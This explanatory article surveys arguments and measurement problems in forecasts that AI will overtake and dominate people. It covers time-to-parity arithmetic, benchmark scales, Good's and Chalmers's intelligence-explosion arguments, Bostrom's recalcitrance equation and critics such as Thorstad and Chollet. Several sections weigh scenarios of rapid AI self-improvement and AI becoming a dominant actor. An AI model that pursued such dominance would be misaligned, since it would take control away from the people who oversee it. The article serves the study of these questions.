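# Relative speed of improvement of machine and human intelligence in forecasts of AI dominance

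## What is being compared, and on what scale

Many forecasters expect artificial intelligence (AI) to overtake people because it improves faster than they do. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, better than the cleverest person at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one such task, so Good reasoned that it would build better machines, which would build better ones still, until human intelligence fell far behind. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces current work on self-improving AI back to that passage. Other writers reply that people will improve too, either by raising their own abilities or by working with the machines and gaining from every advance in them. Checking either view requires first specifying who is on the human side and in what unit ability is measured.

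### Three contests

Good compared the machine with "any man however clever", meaning an unaided person. This comparison is the easiest to forecast because unaided human intelligence barely changes from year to year.

Human enhancement means deliberately raising mental ability by biological or technical means, such as embryo selection or brain implants. A forecaster who expects it is comparing two rates of improvement, because human intelligence also rises, as fast as biology and surgery allow.

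AI alone can also be compared with a human–AI team, a person and an AI system working on the same task (chess players call such teams centaurs). A better model raises the score of the AI alone and usually the team's score as well, so the comparison depends on whether the person still adds anything. If the person accepts every answer the AI gives, or does harm by overruling good ones, the team has no advantage over the AI alone, even if its score is high.

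These are easy to confuse. A program that beats every unaided mathematician on some test may still lose to a mathematician who has the same program. A strong result from a team of people and machines is also poor evidence that people have kept up, since the machine may have done nearly all the work.

Parity here means the point at which AI and people perform equally well, or contribute equally, on a stated measure. Dominance means that AI systems, more than people, determine what happens in a domain or in the world as a whole. AI can go far beyond parity without being dominant, as it has in chess. Lewis (2026) remarks in *General capability* that the best engines would not lose to a human player over any number of games, but people still write the rules, run the tournaments and decide whether engines may enter.

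Whether a machine has reached parity also depends on which people it is compared with. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) criticize AI researchers for tending to use people who are easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators and crowd workers. A model can be far above one such group and below another. They propose measuring each task's difficulty against the world population instead. If a share p of all people would succeed at a task, its level is −log(p), so in base ten a task that one person in a hundred can do is at level 2. Nobody has tested the world population, so they ask a language model to extrapolate from existing samples, mostly from school and reasoning tests. The best version's errors were small where they could check it against groups with known results, but this supports the estimates for schoolchildren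 in countries that run such tests more than the estimates for everyone else.

### The time to parity

A level is how able something is now. Its rate of improvement is how fast the level rises, written here as a yearly growth factor. A factor of 2 means doubling every year, and 1.04 means growth of 4%. The growth factor can itself change, and people often confuse a rising growth factor with fast growth. A machine whose level doubles every year gains more each year, but its growth factor stays at 2. In Ord's example of a changing rate, a measure grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. AI could overtake people without any such acceleration, because a constant growth factor above theirs is enough, given time.

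Suppose that both sides grow exponentially. Let H and M be today's human and machine levels, and g_H and g_M their yearly growth factors. After t years people stand at H × g_H^t and the machine at M × g_M^t. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

t = ln(H/M) / ln(g_M/g_H)

The top of the fraction is the size of the gap and the bottom is the speed at which it closes. If the machine starts behind and g_M is no larger than g_H, the gap never closes. The table shows how long the gap takes to close for a hypothetical machine that starts at one thousandth of the human level, and includes one case with a different starting gap.

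| Case | H/M | Machine growth per year | Human growth per year | Years to parity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast machine | 1,000 | 10-fold | 4% | 3.1 |
| Slower machine | 1,000 | 1.5-fold | 4% | 18.9 |
| Fast machine, and people who use it | 1,000 | 10-fold | 5-fold | 10.0 |
| Fast machine, far larger gap | 1,000,000 | 10-fold | 4% | 6.1 |

The starting gap matters less than one might guess: making it a thousand times larger adds only three years. Ordinary human growth matters hardly at all against a fast machine. If people did not improve in the slightest, parity would come less than three weeks sooner. The use of AI by people is another matter, since it more than triples the wait. It does not remove it, though. By the tenth year people in this example produce about nine million times what they did at the start, and the machine alone has still caught them. (The calculation also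 treats the two growth factors as independent, which they are not. People grow fivefold here because the machine improves, and if it slowed down, so would they.)

The gap between human and machine intelligence can grow as a difference while shrinking as a ratio. Suppose people score 1,000 and a fast-improving machine scores 1, and a year later they score 1,040 and 10. The ratio has fallen from 1,000 to 104, but the difference has grown from 999 to 1,030, so someone who tracked only the difference would conclude that people were pulling away.

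### What "twice as able" requires

These comparisons all divide one level by another, which is meaningful only on a ratio scale, one with equal units and a true zero, like those for mass and duration. The psychologist S. S. Stevens drew up the standard list of scale types in 1946, and *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies it to AI. A leaderboard is an ordinal scale, which ranks model A above model B without showing how far apart they are. An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero, so 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. Training time, energy use and the number of a model's parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) are on ratio scales, but they measure what goes into a machine, while the forecasts are about what it can do.

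When a score carries only order, the formula's forecast depends on how the scores are labeled. Suppose that people score 80 on a test and stay there, while a machine went from 20 to 40 over the past year. The machine's score has doubled, so the formula gives one more year to parity. Now relabel every score s as 2 to the power s/10. Everybody keeps the same rank, but the machine has gone from 4 to 16 and people stand at 256. The machine's score has now quadrupled in a year, so the formula gives two more years. The actual date of parity is the same on both scales, because catching up depends only on order.

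On most AI benchmarks, which are collections of test questions scored by the fraction solved, equal gains in score need not reflect equal gains in ability. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A gain of 20 percentage points might come from a real advance in mathematical skill or from one trick that solves 60 similar problems. Because of how the problems were chosen, a point represents more improvement in some parts of the scale than in others, and one cannot tell which parts without looking at the problems.

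An IQ score is also a rank. Test makers put the raw scores of a sample of people in order and fit the ranks to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A score of 115 therefore means doing better than about 84% of people of the same age, and 130 means better than about 98%. Somebody with an IQ of 150 is not one and a half times as intelligent as somebody with 100. Because test makers reset the average to 100 with each new edition, the scores do not show a rise across the whole population, such as the Flynn effect of the twentieth century. Only about one person in 30,000 reaches 160, and far above that there is nobody left to rank against, so a machine that outperformed everyone would have no meaningful IQ.

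Chess ratings come closer to what the formula needs, but they raise another difficulty. Under the Elo system, a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one. An engine that gained 100 points every year would improve linearly in rating, while its odds against a fixed opponent would grow about 1.8-fold a year. Ord's point is that both descriptions are correct, so whether progress in computer chess has been linear or exponential depends on the measure used.

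### Whether general capability has an axis at all

Lewis extends this to argue that there is no good vertical axis for AI capability in general. A measurement relies on two connections, one between the score and the skill tested, and another between that skill and whatever one cares about. Loose connections are enough for ranking, so a pupil who scores 6 out of 10 is probably better at mathematics than one who scores 4. But nobody thinks the first pupil is 50% better at mathematics, because saying how much better requires a connection that is almost a law of nature. Sprinting meets that standard, since running 100 metres in half the time is being twice as fast, but football does not, even though sprinting is part of it.

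Pooling many benchmarks does not obviously help. The usual method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, gives each model m a capability C_m and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b, and assumes that

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100% and α_b is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer then finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit a large table of scores. The research group Epoch AI computes its Epoch Capabilities Index with this equation. On a benchmark with α_b set to 1, a model that scores 88% comes out three units above one that scores 27%. But the three units come from the curve, which the modeller chose. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports the same objection from the theory of human testing: any order-preserving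 change to the fitted abilities yields an equally valid model. The zero is a convention too. Lewis notes that the model GPT-5 first had an index score of 2.7 and later one of 150, because Epoch had changed the scale.

There may be no single scale for measuring intelligence. Perrier warns that one system can beat another on some tasks and trail it on others, so that neither is better overall. Lizka found an example from December 2025, when one Google model solved about 40% of FrontierMath's ordinary problems and 20% of its hardest, while another solved about 60% of the ordinary problems and 5% of the hardest.

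*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) is one attempt to build the missing scale. It tests whether models can find the rule behind a sequence and continue it. For example, the sequence Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro lists Mediterranean countries clockwise. An item's difficulty is the number of bits needed to specify the rule to a reference language model that has seen the sequence, plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens (word fragments) that the model uses to work out the answer. Each additional bit doubles the search that a general-purpose solver would need. The scale therefore has a true zero and a unit that doesn't depend on human performance, and examiners can rate the difficulty of items that no existing system can solve. Twelve language models took the first version, and their success fell as difficulty rose (a rank correlation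 of −0.79). Even on this scale, "twice as able" is ambiguous, because a machine that goes from 20 bits to 40 doubles its ability but multiplies its search about a million times, and a forecaster could plot either. The test also covers only one kind of thinking.

Lewis's argument weakens forecasts of parity, but only to a limited extent. A forecaster needs only a scale on which past progress has followed a regular trend and people have a known place, and can then extend the trend. This does not have to be the true scale of intelligence, if there is one. But the argument does undermine confidence that the trend is regular. Designers pick benchmarks that can tell current models apart, so any trend partly reflects their choices. If newer tests are more sensitive to small differences in ability than older ones, steady progress will seem to speed up when the new tests replace the old ones.

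### Task length, cost and equivalent workers

In practice, forecasters mostly use quantities that already have units, such as the length of task an AI can manage. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from the evaluation group METR, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. Minutes have a true zero and everyone understands them, but how many minutes a task takes depends on who does it. On repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, a difference of about two to four doublings in the measure. It is also unclear whether twice the minutes means twice the ability. Lewis cites horizons of 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for its successor, Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional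 to minutes, that one update would have added more ability than all previous AI progress. Ord adds that even an infinite horizon would show only perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, and such a system might still learn slowly or lack originality.

Another option is to compare what a person charges for a job with what the AI costs to do it equally well. Lizka thinks such comparisons are sound for tasks that AI can already do. This restriction is serious because it excludes jobs that AI cannot do at any price, and dominance may depend on those jobs. Prices also fall for reasons unrelated to ability, such as cheaper chips. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad available, but grants that the price people will pay for a better model shows how much they value the improvement, not how large it is.

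Models of economic growth generally measure AI by the number of human workers it is equivalent to. If an AI can do a researcher's job, its research effort is the available computing power multiplied by the efficiency with which it turns that power into work. The much-quoted estimate that AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year uses this unit, which fits the time-to-parity formula well, since two hundred researchers are twice as many as one hundred. The count leaves out how good each worker is. Ord observes that a model built on it describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence, and he regards it as something of a lower bound because AI could become cleverer as well as more numerous. The count can also overstate research effort, because it assumes an AI that can do the whole job. If the AI can do only nine tenths of it, more copies will not do the rest.

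## Theoretical arguments that machines will improve faster than people

Writers argued that machines would improve faster than people decades before there was any trend in AI ability to extrapolate. They argued for two conclusions that are easily confused. The first is that machines will overtake people. The second is that improvement will then feed on itself until machines are enormously far ahead, which Good called an "intelligence explosion". Overtaking requires much weaker assumptions. If human ability stays constant, a machine that gains the same amount every year will eventually pass it. So will a machine whose yearly gains shrink, unless they shrink so fast that its ability levels off below the human level. Most published objections are to the explosion.

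### A machine that designs its successor

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) expected machines to design every machine after the first ultraintelligent one. He reasoned that such a machine would be better than people at every intellectual task, including design, so it could design a better machine than people had, and therefore one better than itself.

Good's argument does not address speed. For an explosion to occur, each new machine must also be a large enough improvement to matter, the steps must not take longer and longer, and somebody must want the next machine. Good's definition requires a machine to beat everyone at everything, so such a machine must be better at design, but a real system that beats everyone at most things may not be.

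The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, filled in much of what Good had left out. He uses "AI" for artificial intelligence of at least human level, "AI+" for AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for AI as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, "absent defeaters", which are anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a war or a decision not to.

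He supports the first premise by arguing that people will be able to emulate a brain on a computer, and also that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, people should be able to produce it faster. He supports the second by appealing to extendible methods, which are ways of making intelligence that are easy to improve. Programmers can improve almost any program, but human reproduction is not obviously extendible, he notes, because better sex does not produce more intelligent children.

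The explosion depends on the third premise, which rests on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the 49th is over a hundred times as intelligent as the original designer. Chalmers describes how this could fail. A 10% gain might lead to only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even over infinitely many generations, those gains compound to only 21%. If each gain is instead nine tenths of the one before (10%, 9%, 8.1%), intelligence still never reaches three times its original level, so there can be no explosion even when the thesis is nearly right.

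Chalmers offers one piece of evidence for the thesis. He says the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was small, yet it allowed Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained. He adds that the example conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. Both criticisms are fair, though Chalmers does not claim to have proved the thesis. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his answer to 26 commentaries, he writes that the prospects for an intelligence explosion may depend largely on it, and regrets that none of the commentators discussed it.

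The same reply contains an apt parody of Good's argument, which Chalmers heard from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. A superteacher is one whom people have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Since teaching includes teaching teachers, a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen. A teacher who is 10% better does not reliably produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the pupil's brain ultimately sets a limit that no teacher can change. Good's argument avoids the same objection only if machine designers can change whatever limits the next machine.

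### The pace of computing and the pace of brains

Other writers compared two growth rates directly, without considering self-improvement. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) wrote in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* that the information-handling capacity of computers had been growing "about ten million times faster" than that of nervous systems did during human evolution.

The figure is about right as a ratio of doubling times. Moravec put an insect's nervous system at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) and a human brain at about 100 million MIPS, a difference of just under 27 doublings. Evolution took roughly 500 million years to produce that difference, or about 19 million years per doubling. By his count, computer power doubled every two years until the 1970s and every year by the late 1990s, so the ratio is between about nine and nineteen million. His estimate for the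 brain was a risky extrapolation from the retina, but a thousandfold error in that estimate would still leave the ratio in the millions, because the ratio depends on the number of doublings.

The ratio matters less to a forecast than its size suggests. Nobody expects people to keep up by evolving larger brains, and human evolution is so slow that a machine improving by 10% a year would overtake people as surely as one that doubles every year. Moravec's comparison only sets the human growth factor to 1 in the formula for the time to parity.

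The inventor Ray Kurzweil starts from the premise that the capacity of biological thinking is nearly fixed, while that of machines grows exponentially. In *Turing's Prophecy*, he treats Moore's law, the regular doubling of what a computer chip can hold, as one instance of a wider law that technological progress accelerates. His figures show some acceleration. He writes that, for the same price, computer memory became about 100 million times more powerful in the 47 years after 1948, and 16,000 times in the last 20 of those years. That is a doubling roughly every 26 months in the first 27 years and every 17 months in the last 20.

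All this concerns hardware, and a forecast about AI needs some link from hardware to ability. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain*, proposed that AI performance tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster machines. Thorstad replies that performance grows far more slowly. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, which found that computing power had grown exponentially in each field while performance had improved about linearly. He adds that the number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

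Some of this contrast comes from the choice of scale, since the chess and Go results are in Elo ratings, where linear gains already mean exponentially better odds. But Kurzweil largely agrees with Thorstad about the output. When the writer Kevin Kelly asked him for evidence that AI itself was improving exponentially, Kurzweil replied that each further level of ability takes an exponential improvement in computation and algorithms, "so we can expect to add levels linearly". Kelly, who printed the reply in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, rightly calls this almost the opposite of an intelligence explosion. Still, linear improvement is enough for machines to overtake people, whose abilities are not improving, and Kurzweil was defending a date for machines to reach the human level.

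It was never clear how far behind the brain computers started. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, describes a 1992 workshop where a minority thought that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's raw power. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case computers might be short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the two estimates differ by about 35 years of progress. Vinge thought that if the gap was as large as the second group suspected, hardware might stop improving before it closed, because people would be unable to automate the design of ever more complicated chips.

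### Amplified people

Vinge listed four ways that superhuman intelligence could arise, not all of them through AI: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human mind. He called the work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification, and thought it was very likely a much easier route than pure AI because the hardest development problems have already been solved in people. He guessed that even in 1993 a person with a PhD and a good workstation could get full marks on any written intelligence test. He suggested projects such as chess tournaments open to teams of people and computers.

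Vinge expected advances in AI to help amplify human intelligence, and advances in amplification to help AI, so people would share in the machines' progress. But they would not necessarily stay ahead. Chalmers points out that an enhanced brain still has a biological core, which limits its speed and probably some of the ways it can think. He therefore suspects that enhancement is at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion, after which either the enhanced brain dispenses with its biological part or entirely new systems take over.

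Chalmers also sets the human baseline at present standards and counts people with brain implants or other non-biological thinking parts as artificial. He would therefore class an implanted person who is more intelligent than anyone alive today as AI+, while Vinge would call the same person an amplified human. So the two could agree about every future event and still disagree about whether people had kept up with machines.

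In these arguments, people have little prospect of improving quickly without implants or machines. The economist Robin Hanson objected to Chalmers that rising IQ scores and cultural development would lead to superintelligence by themselves. Chalmers answered that the Flynn effect, at three points a decade, would add perhaps 90 IQ points in 300 years. He thought this could bring people to the level of AI+ within centuries at best, and nowhere near AI++. His answer assumes that the effect will continue, which favors Hanson's position.

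### Speed, copies, editing and hardware

Machines have several lasting advantages over brains. Some give a machine a one-time increase in intelligence, but only those that make it improve faster belong in its growth factor.

| Advantage | Effect on the level of ability | Effect on the rate of improvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | More thinking per day, of the same quality | Shortens each round of design, if thinking is the slow part |
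| Copying | Many equally able workers at once | Multiplies research effort, and every new copy starts with what the original had learned |
| Editability | None until somebody makes an edit | Lets designers change the thinking part itself, as teachers cannot |
| Added hardware | Larger systems, or more of them | Raises research effort for as long as the hardware keeps growing |

Good expected computers to switch perhaps a million times faster than the brain, but thought an ultraintelligent machine would also have to do a great many things in parallel. Vinge calls a mind that is merely fast "weakly superhuman", and doubts that speed alone would make a mind much more insightful. He imagines running a dog's mind at very high speed and asks whether a thousand years of a dog's life would produce any human insight.

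A machine's speed affects the rate of improvement only when the machine works on its own successors. Chalmers gives a simple version of this argument, taken from the AI researchers Ray Solomonoff and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose that computer speed doubles with every two years of the designers' working time. Once the designers run on the chips they design, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, then six months, then three. These times add up to four years, by which point speed would be infinite if physics allowed it. The designers never get smarter, and each doubling still takes two years of their own working time. Yudkowsky later marked his version obsolete. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* recast the subject as a question about the returns on reinvested thinking and called it an open problem.

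Chalmers thinks that speed and copies would be almost enough even if machines could never be much cleverer than people. He imagines a being that achieves in one second as much as the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years of building the atomic bomb. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so the same number of workers thinking at Good's million-fold speed would finish in under three minutes. But most of the project was enriching uranium, which fast thinking alone could not have done.

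Copying knowledge directly is the machine advantage that people lack most completely. Even a child of two physicists has to learn physics from scratch. As a field grows, newcomers take longer to reach its frontier. Thorstad, who is sceptical of nearly all the other arguments here, grants that this helps slow research and that it would slow machines less.

### Design effort and resistance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put these considerations into one equation in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Thorstad examines in detail. The rate at which a system's intelligence I improves equals the design effort D that goes into it, divided by the system's resistance to improvement R:

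dI/dt = D/R

Bostrom calls D "optimization power" and R, the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence, "recalcitrance". The equation is close to a definition, so its predictions depend on how D and R change as I rises. The table shows four possibilities for a machine that does all its own design work, so that D is proportional to I. The machine starts at level 1 and at first improves by half a unit a year.

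| Resistance as I rises | Equation | Level after 2 years | Level after 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falls as 1/I | dI/dt = 0.5 I² | Infinite | – |
| Stays constant | dI/dt = 0.5 I | 2.7 | 148 |
| Rises as I | dI/dt = 0.5 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Rises as I² | dI/dt = 0.5/I | 1.7 | 3.3 |

Only the top row is an explosion in the strict sense, with intelligence going to infinity at a definite date. Constant resistance gives ordinary exponential growth. In the last two rows, the growth factor falls every year, but the machine still improves without limit and would eventually pass any fixed human level.

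Bostrom's own example belongs with the top row. He supposes that resistance falls as 1/I and that the outside world contributes a constant effort, equal at the start to the machine's own. Then dI/dt = cI(1 + I). If c is set so that outside effort alone would double intelligence every 18 months, the solution is

I(t) = 2^(t/18) / (2 − 2^(t/18))

with t in months. Intelligence doubles after 7.5 months, is about 25 times its starting level after 17, and goes to infinity at 18.

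Curves of this kind have a poor record. Thorstad recalls that in 1960 von Foerster and colleagues fitted one to world population, which had been growing at an accelerating rate, and it predicted an infinite population in 2026. There are now a little over eight billion people. For the argument to hold, resistance would have to keep falling while intelligence rose by many orders of magnitude, so it is not enough to show that resistance is falling now.

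Bostrom cites Moore's law and progress in software as reasons to expect the effort needed for each gain in capacity to fall. If capacity doubled every 18 months under constant design effort, then each unit of gain must have taken less effort as capacity rose. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant. He cites an economic estimate that each doubling of chip capacity took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. He finds the same pattern in drug development, where a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first, and argues that this would still be true if a machine did the fishing.

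His conclusion that resistance has been rising does not follow for hardware. Bostrom defines resistance as effort per unit of gain, but the eighteen-fold rise is in effort per doubling. A doubling at the end of the period took eighteen times the effort of one at the beginning and added more than a million times as many transistors. Resistance per transistor therefore fell enormously, only somewhat less than Bostrom had supposed. If research effort had grown in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, it would have grown much faster than the effort each doubling required.

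Thorstad's case against Bostrom therefore depends on his other claim, that intelligence rises much more slowly than hardware. Doubling the hardware may make one artificial researcher only slightly more intelligent, but it also makes it possible to run twice as many copies. Research effort can then grow as fast as hardware even if no single machine becomes much more intelligent. How much this helps Bostrom's argument depends on the returns to research, which economists have tried to estimate, and on whether twice as many researchers would discover nearly twice as much, which is doubtful if they all need the same experiments.

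### Bottlenecks and the example of civilisation

Even one step that can't be sped up limits how fast a whole process can go. If that step takes a tenth of the total time, making everything else a thousand times faster makes the whole process about 9.9 times faster, and even infinite speed in the other steps would make it only 10 times faster. Thorstad expects AI research to contain many such steps. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and the transistors on the best chips are already only about ten atoms across.

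Kelly coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back scientific progress. He argues that no mind could work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about everything ever published, because that requires data from experiments that haven't been done yet.

The best reply is that AI research has unusually few of these bottlenecks. Most of its experiments are programs, which don't require laboratory animals or decades of waiting, although they do need computers, which are in limited supply. A tenfold speed-up is also large when the question is whether machines will overtake people. And bottlenecks can work against people, who are often the slow step in a human–AI team where the machine does its part in seconds.

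In a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that civilisation, and science in particular, already improves itself, because scientists make better instruments and computers, which lead to better science. By Good's reasoning, this should have caused an explosion long ago. Chollet instead sees roughly linear progress, even though the number of researchers has grown exponentially and their tools have improved. He argues that later discoveries are harder and that a larger field spends more of its time on communication and training.

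Chollet has identified a real case of recursive improvement that did not run away, and the other side has no real case to match it. But science is an imperfect guide to AI, for two reasons. Whether its progress is "linear" depends on how one counts discoveries, and there is no agreed unit. More importantly, the progress he describes does not increase the number of researchers, because a better telescope does not produce more astronomers. For much of history, progress did have that effect. Better farming fed more people, and more people had more ideas, including ideas about farming. That is one explanation for the accelerating population growth that von Foerster extrapolated. The acceleration ended when richer families stopped having more children. If money can buy artificial researchers, greater output could again lead to more research. Progress might still not explode, for the reasons that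 Chollet and Thorstad give. But the recent history of science is weak evidence about what would happen, because it relied on human researchers, who take 25 years to raise and train.

### Many kinds of intelligence

Kelly argues that the expectation of superhuman AI rests on five assumptions that lack evidence: AI is already getting smarter exponentially, it will become a general-purpose intelligence, people can make human intelligence in silicon, intelligence can grow without limit, and a superintelligence could solve most human problems. He spends longest disputing an idea underlying all five, that intelligence is a single quantity like loudness. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, and a squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Engineers also face trade-offs, so he thinks a mind that does everything will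 do each thing less well than a specialised mind could.

This is a strong objection to phrases like "a thousand times smarter than a human". It is a weaker objection to the argument that machines will overtake people, because Chalmers had already restated that argument without assuming general intelligence. His version requires some ability G, perhaps programming, such that systems with more of it can create systems with proportionately more still. It also requires that an ability H that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, rises whenever G rises far enough. Both can be quite specific skills, so the argument doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. It does depend on which abilities are correlated with G. Programming ability might explode without improving the ability to make peace, for example. Chalmers calls this an open question but suspects that enough abilities would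 improve with G to make the explosion interesting.

Kelly also concedes more than he seems to notice. He writes that no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task, but that machines as a class can beat any individual at running, lifting and precision cutting. A class of machines is enough for most purposes, just as factories could use machines that each did only part of a labourer's work.

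The other assumptions that Kelly questions vary in importance. Whether silicon can support human-like thought hardly matters to a forecast about what machines can do, because machines could reach the right answers by thinking in a very different way. Intelligence can also have a limit, as long as the limit is well above the human level. Kelly asks why people could not already be at the maximum, but Chalmers argues that it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached it. On exponential improvement, Kelly could find no measure of AI's output that doubled at regular intervals. METR's time horizon has since become one, though it measures ability in minutes of human work, which is an awkward unit.

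### Room above the best people

Kaj Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence*, looked for evidence about this ceiling in research on human experts. He was answering a worry that the world is too unpredictable for much more intelligence to be useful. Small errors in a weather model, for example, grow until the forecast is worthless, and forecasting further ahead takes exponentially more measurement and computing. Sotala accepts that such limits exist but doubts that people are close to them.

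Sotala draws on psychology to argue that experts recognise patterns and, when a situation is unfamiliar, run a mental simulation of it. People's simulations usually involve only about three causes and six steps. Computer models already handle thousands of variables, although combining very different kinds of knowledge in one simulation would be harder than running today's models. Sotala's best evidence that slightly larger simulations would make predictions much more accurate comes from forecasting tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues. The best participants, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, they scored 0.25 after the first year, against 0.37 for the rest, and 0.07 after the second. Some of them spent only a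 few hours a day on forecasting, so Sotala infers that they were not weighing vastly more factors than the other participants.

He adds Yudkowsky's evolutionary argument that large gains in ability cannot always require exponentially more hardware, because a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. This is useful to weigh against Thorstad's surveys, but as Chollet points out, much of what separates people from chimpanzees is knowledge built up over thousands of generations.

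The tournament results also show that people have room to improve, because human superforecasters got better through technique, practice and teamwork. Sotala reviews evidence that experience teaches very little where feedback is poor. Weather forecasters quickly learn whether they were right and become good at their work, while intelligence analysts may never find out and often do not become good at theirs. Machines need feedback too, and greater speed will not let them learn the outcome of next decade's politics any sooner.

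Sotala concludes that the limits of prediction do not meaningfully cap AI's abilities, and he knows of no solid minimum for the time AI would need to reach a superhuman level. He therefore considers it plausible that AI could become a major or even dominant actor within days or weeks. But he has shown only that the literature on expertise does not rule this out, since the lack of a known minimum time is not evidence that the time will be short.

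### Premises that need measurement

Some of the premises need no further evidence: designing machines is an intellectual activity, and programs are easier to copy and edit than brains. Most of the others are claims about quantities. The argument that machines will overtake people holds only if machine ability keeps rising past the human level, which trends in AI performance can test. Unaided human ability must also stay nearly constant, and a century of psychological test scores provides evidence on this. If amplified people count as people, the argument also requires that a machine alone will eventually do as well as a person who has the same machine, and experiments can compare the two directly.

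An intelligence explosion also requires feedback strong enough to outpace the growing difficulty of research. Good's definition and Bostrom's equation don't determine how strong the feedback is. Its strength depends on how much more research gets done when the AI improves, how much improvement that research produces, and how much of the work consists of steps that stay slow.

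## Models of growth in AI and human research effort

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) multiply two trends in AI to get the much-quoted figure of 25-fold yearly growth in AI research effort. They compare this with growth in the number of human researchers and conclude that AI research effort is growing "more than 500x faster". They count an AI system as a thousand researchers if it would take a thousand extra people to match its contribution without it. They expect the difference in growth rates to continue after AI research effort equals human research effort.

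### Where the 25-fold figure comes from

Running a trained model, called inference, takes less computing power each year for the same quality of answer. MacAskill and Moorhouse put this gain at about 10-fold a year. Companies also install more chips for inference, which increases the available computing power about 2.5-fold a year. A company that used both gains to run more copies of equally capable models could run 10 × 2.5 = 25 times as many after a year.

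The evidence for the 10 is mainly a fall in prices. In late 2022 OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5. By early 2025 a small model that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, cost about $0.04, a 500-fold drop in under three years. For the 2.5, they cite the total computing power of Nvidia's AI chips, which had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. As a check, they multiply the growth in AI companies' revenue (two- to threefold a year) by the yearly gain in computation per dollar (1.35-fold) and get about 2.7.

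The factor of 10 is probably too high. Prices fall partly because chips get cheaper, and the factor of 2.5 already includes the extra computation that cheaper chips allow, so multiplying the two counts some hardware progress twice. The theoretical argument for the 10 is also weak. Effective training compute (the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) was growing more than tenfold a year, and the argument relies on the main text's assumption that doubling it roughly halves the cost of running a model of given ability. But according to a footnote, halving that cost for language models takes four times the effective training compute, so a tenfold increase would cut the cost only about 3.2-fold.

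*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a more recent estimate, by Gundlach and colleagues, of how fast the computation needed for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has fallen. Excluding hardware improvements, it fell about 3.2-fold a year, which agrees with the footnote, though this estimate comes from a small number of open models over a short period. Replacing 10 with 3.2 gives growth in AI research effort of about eightfold a year.

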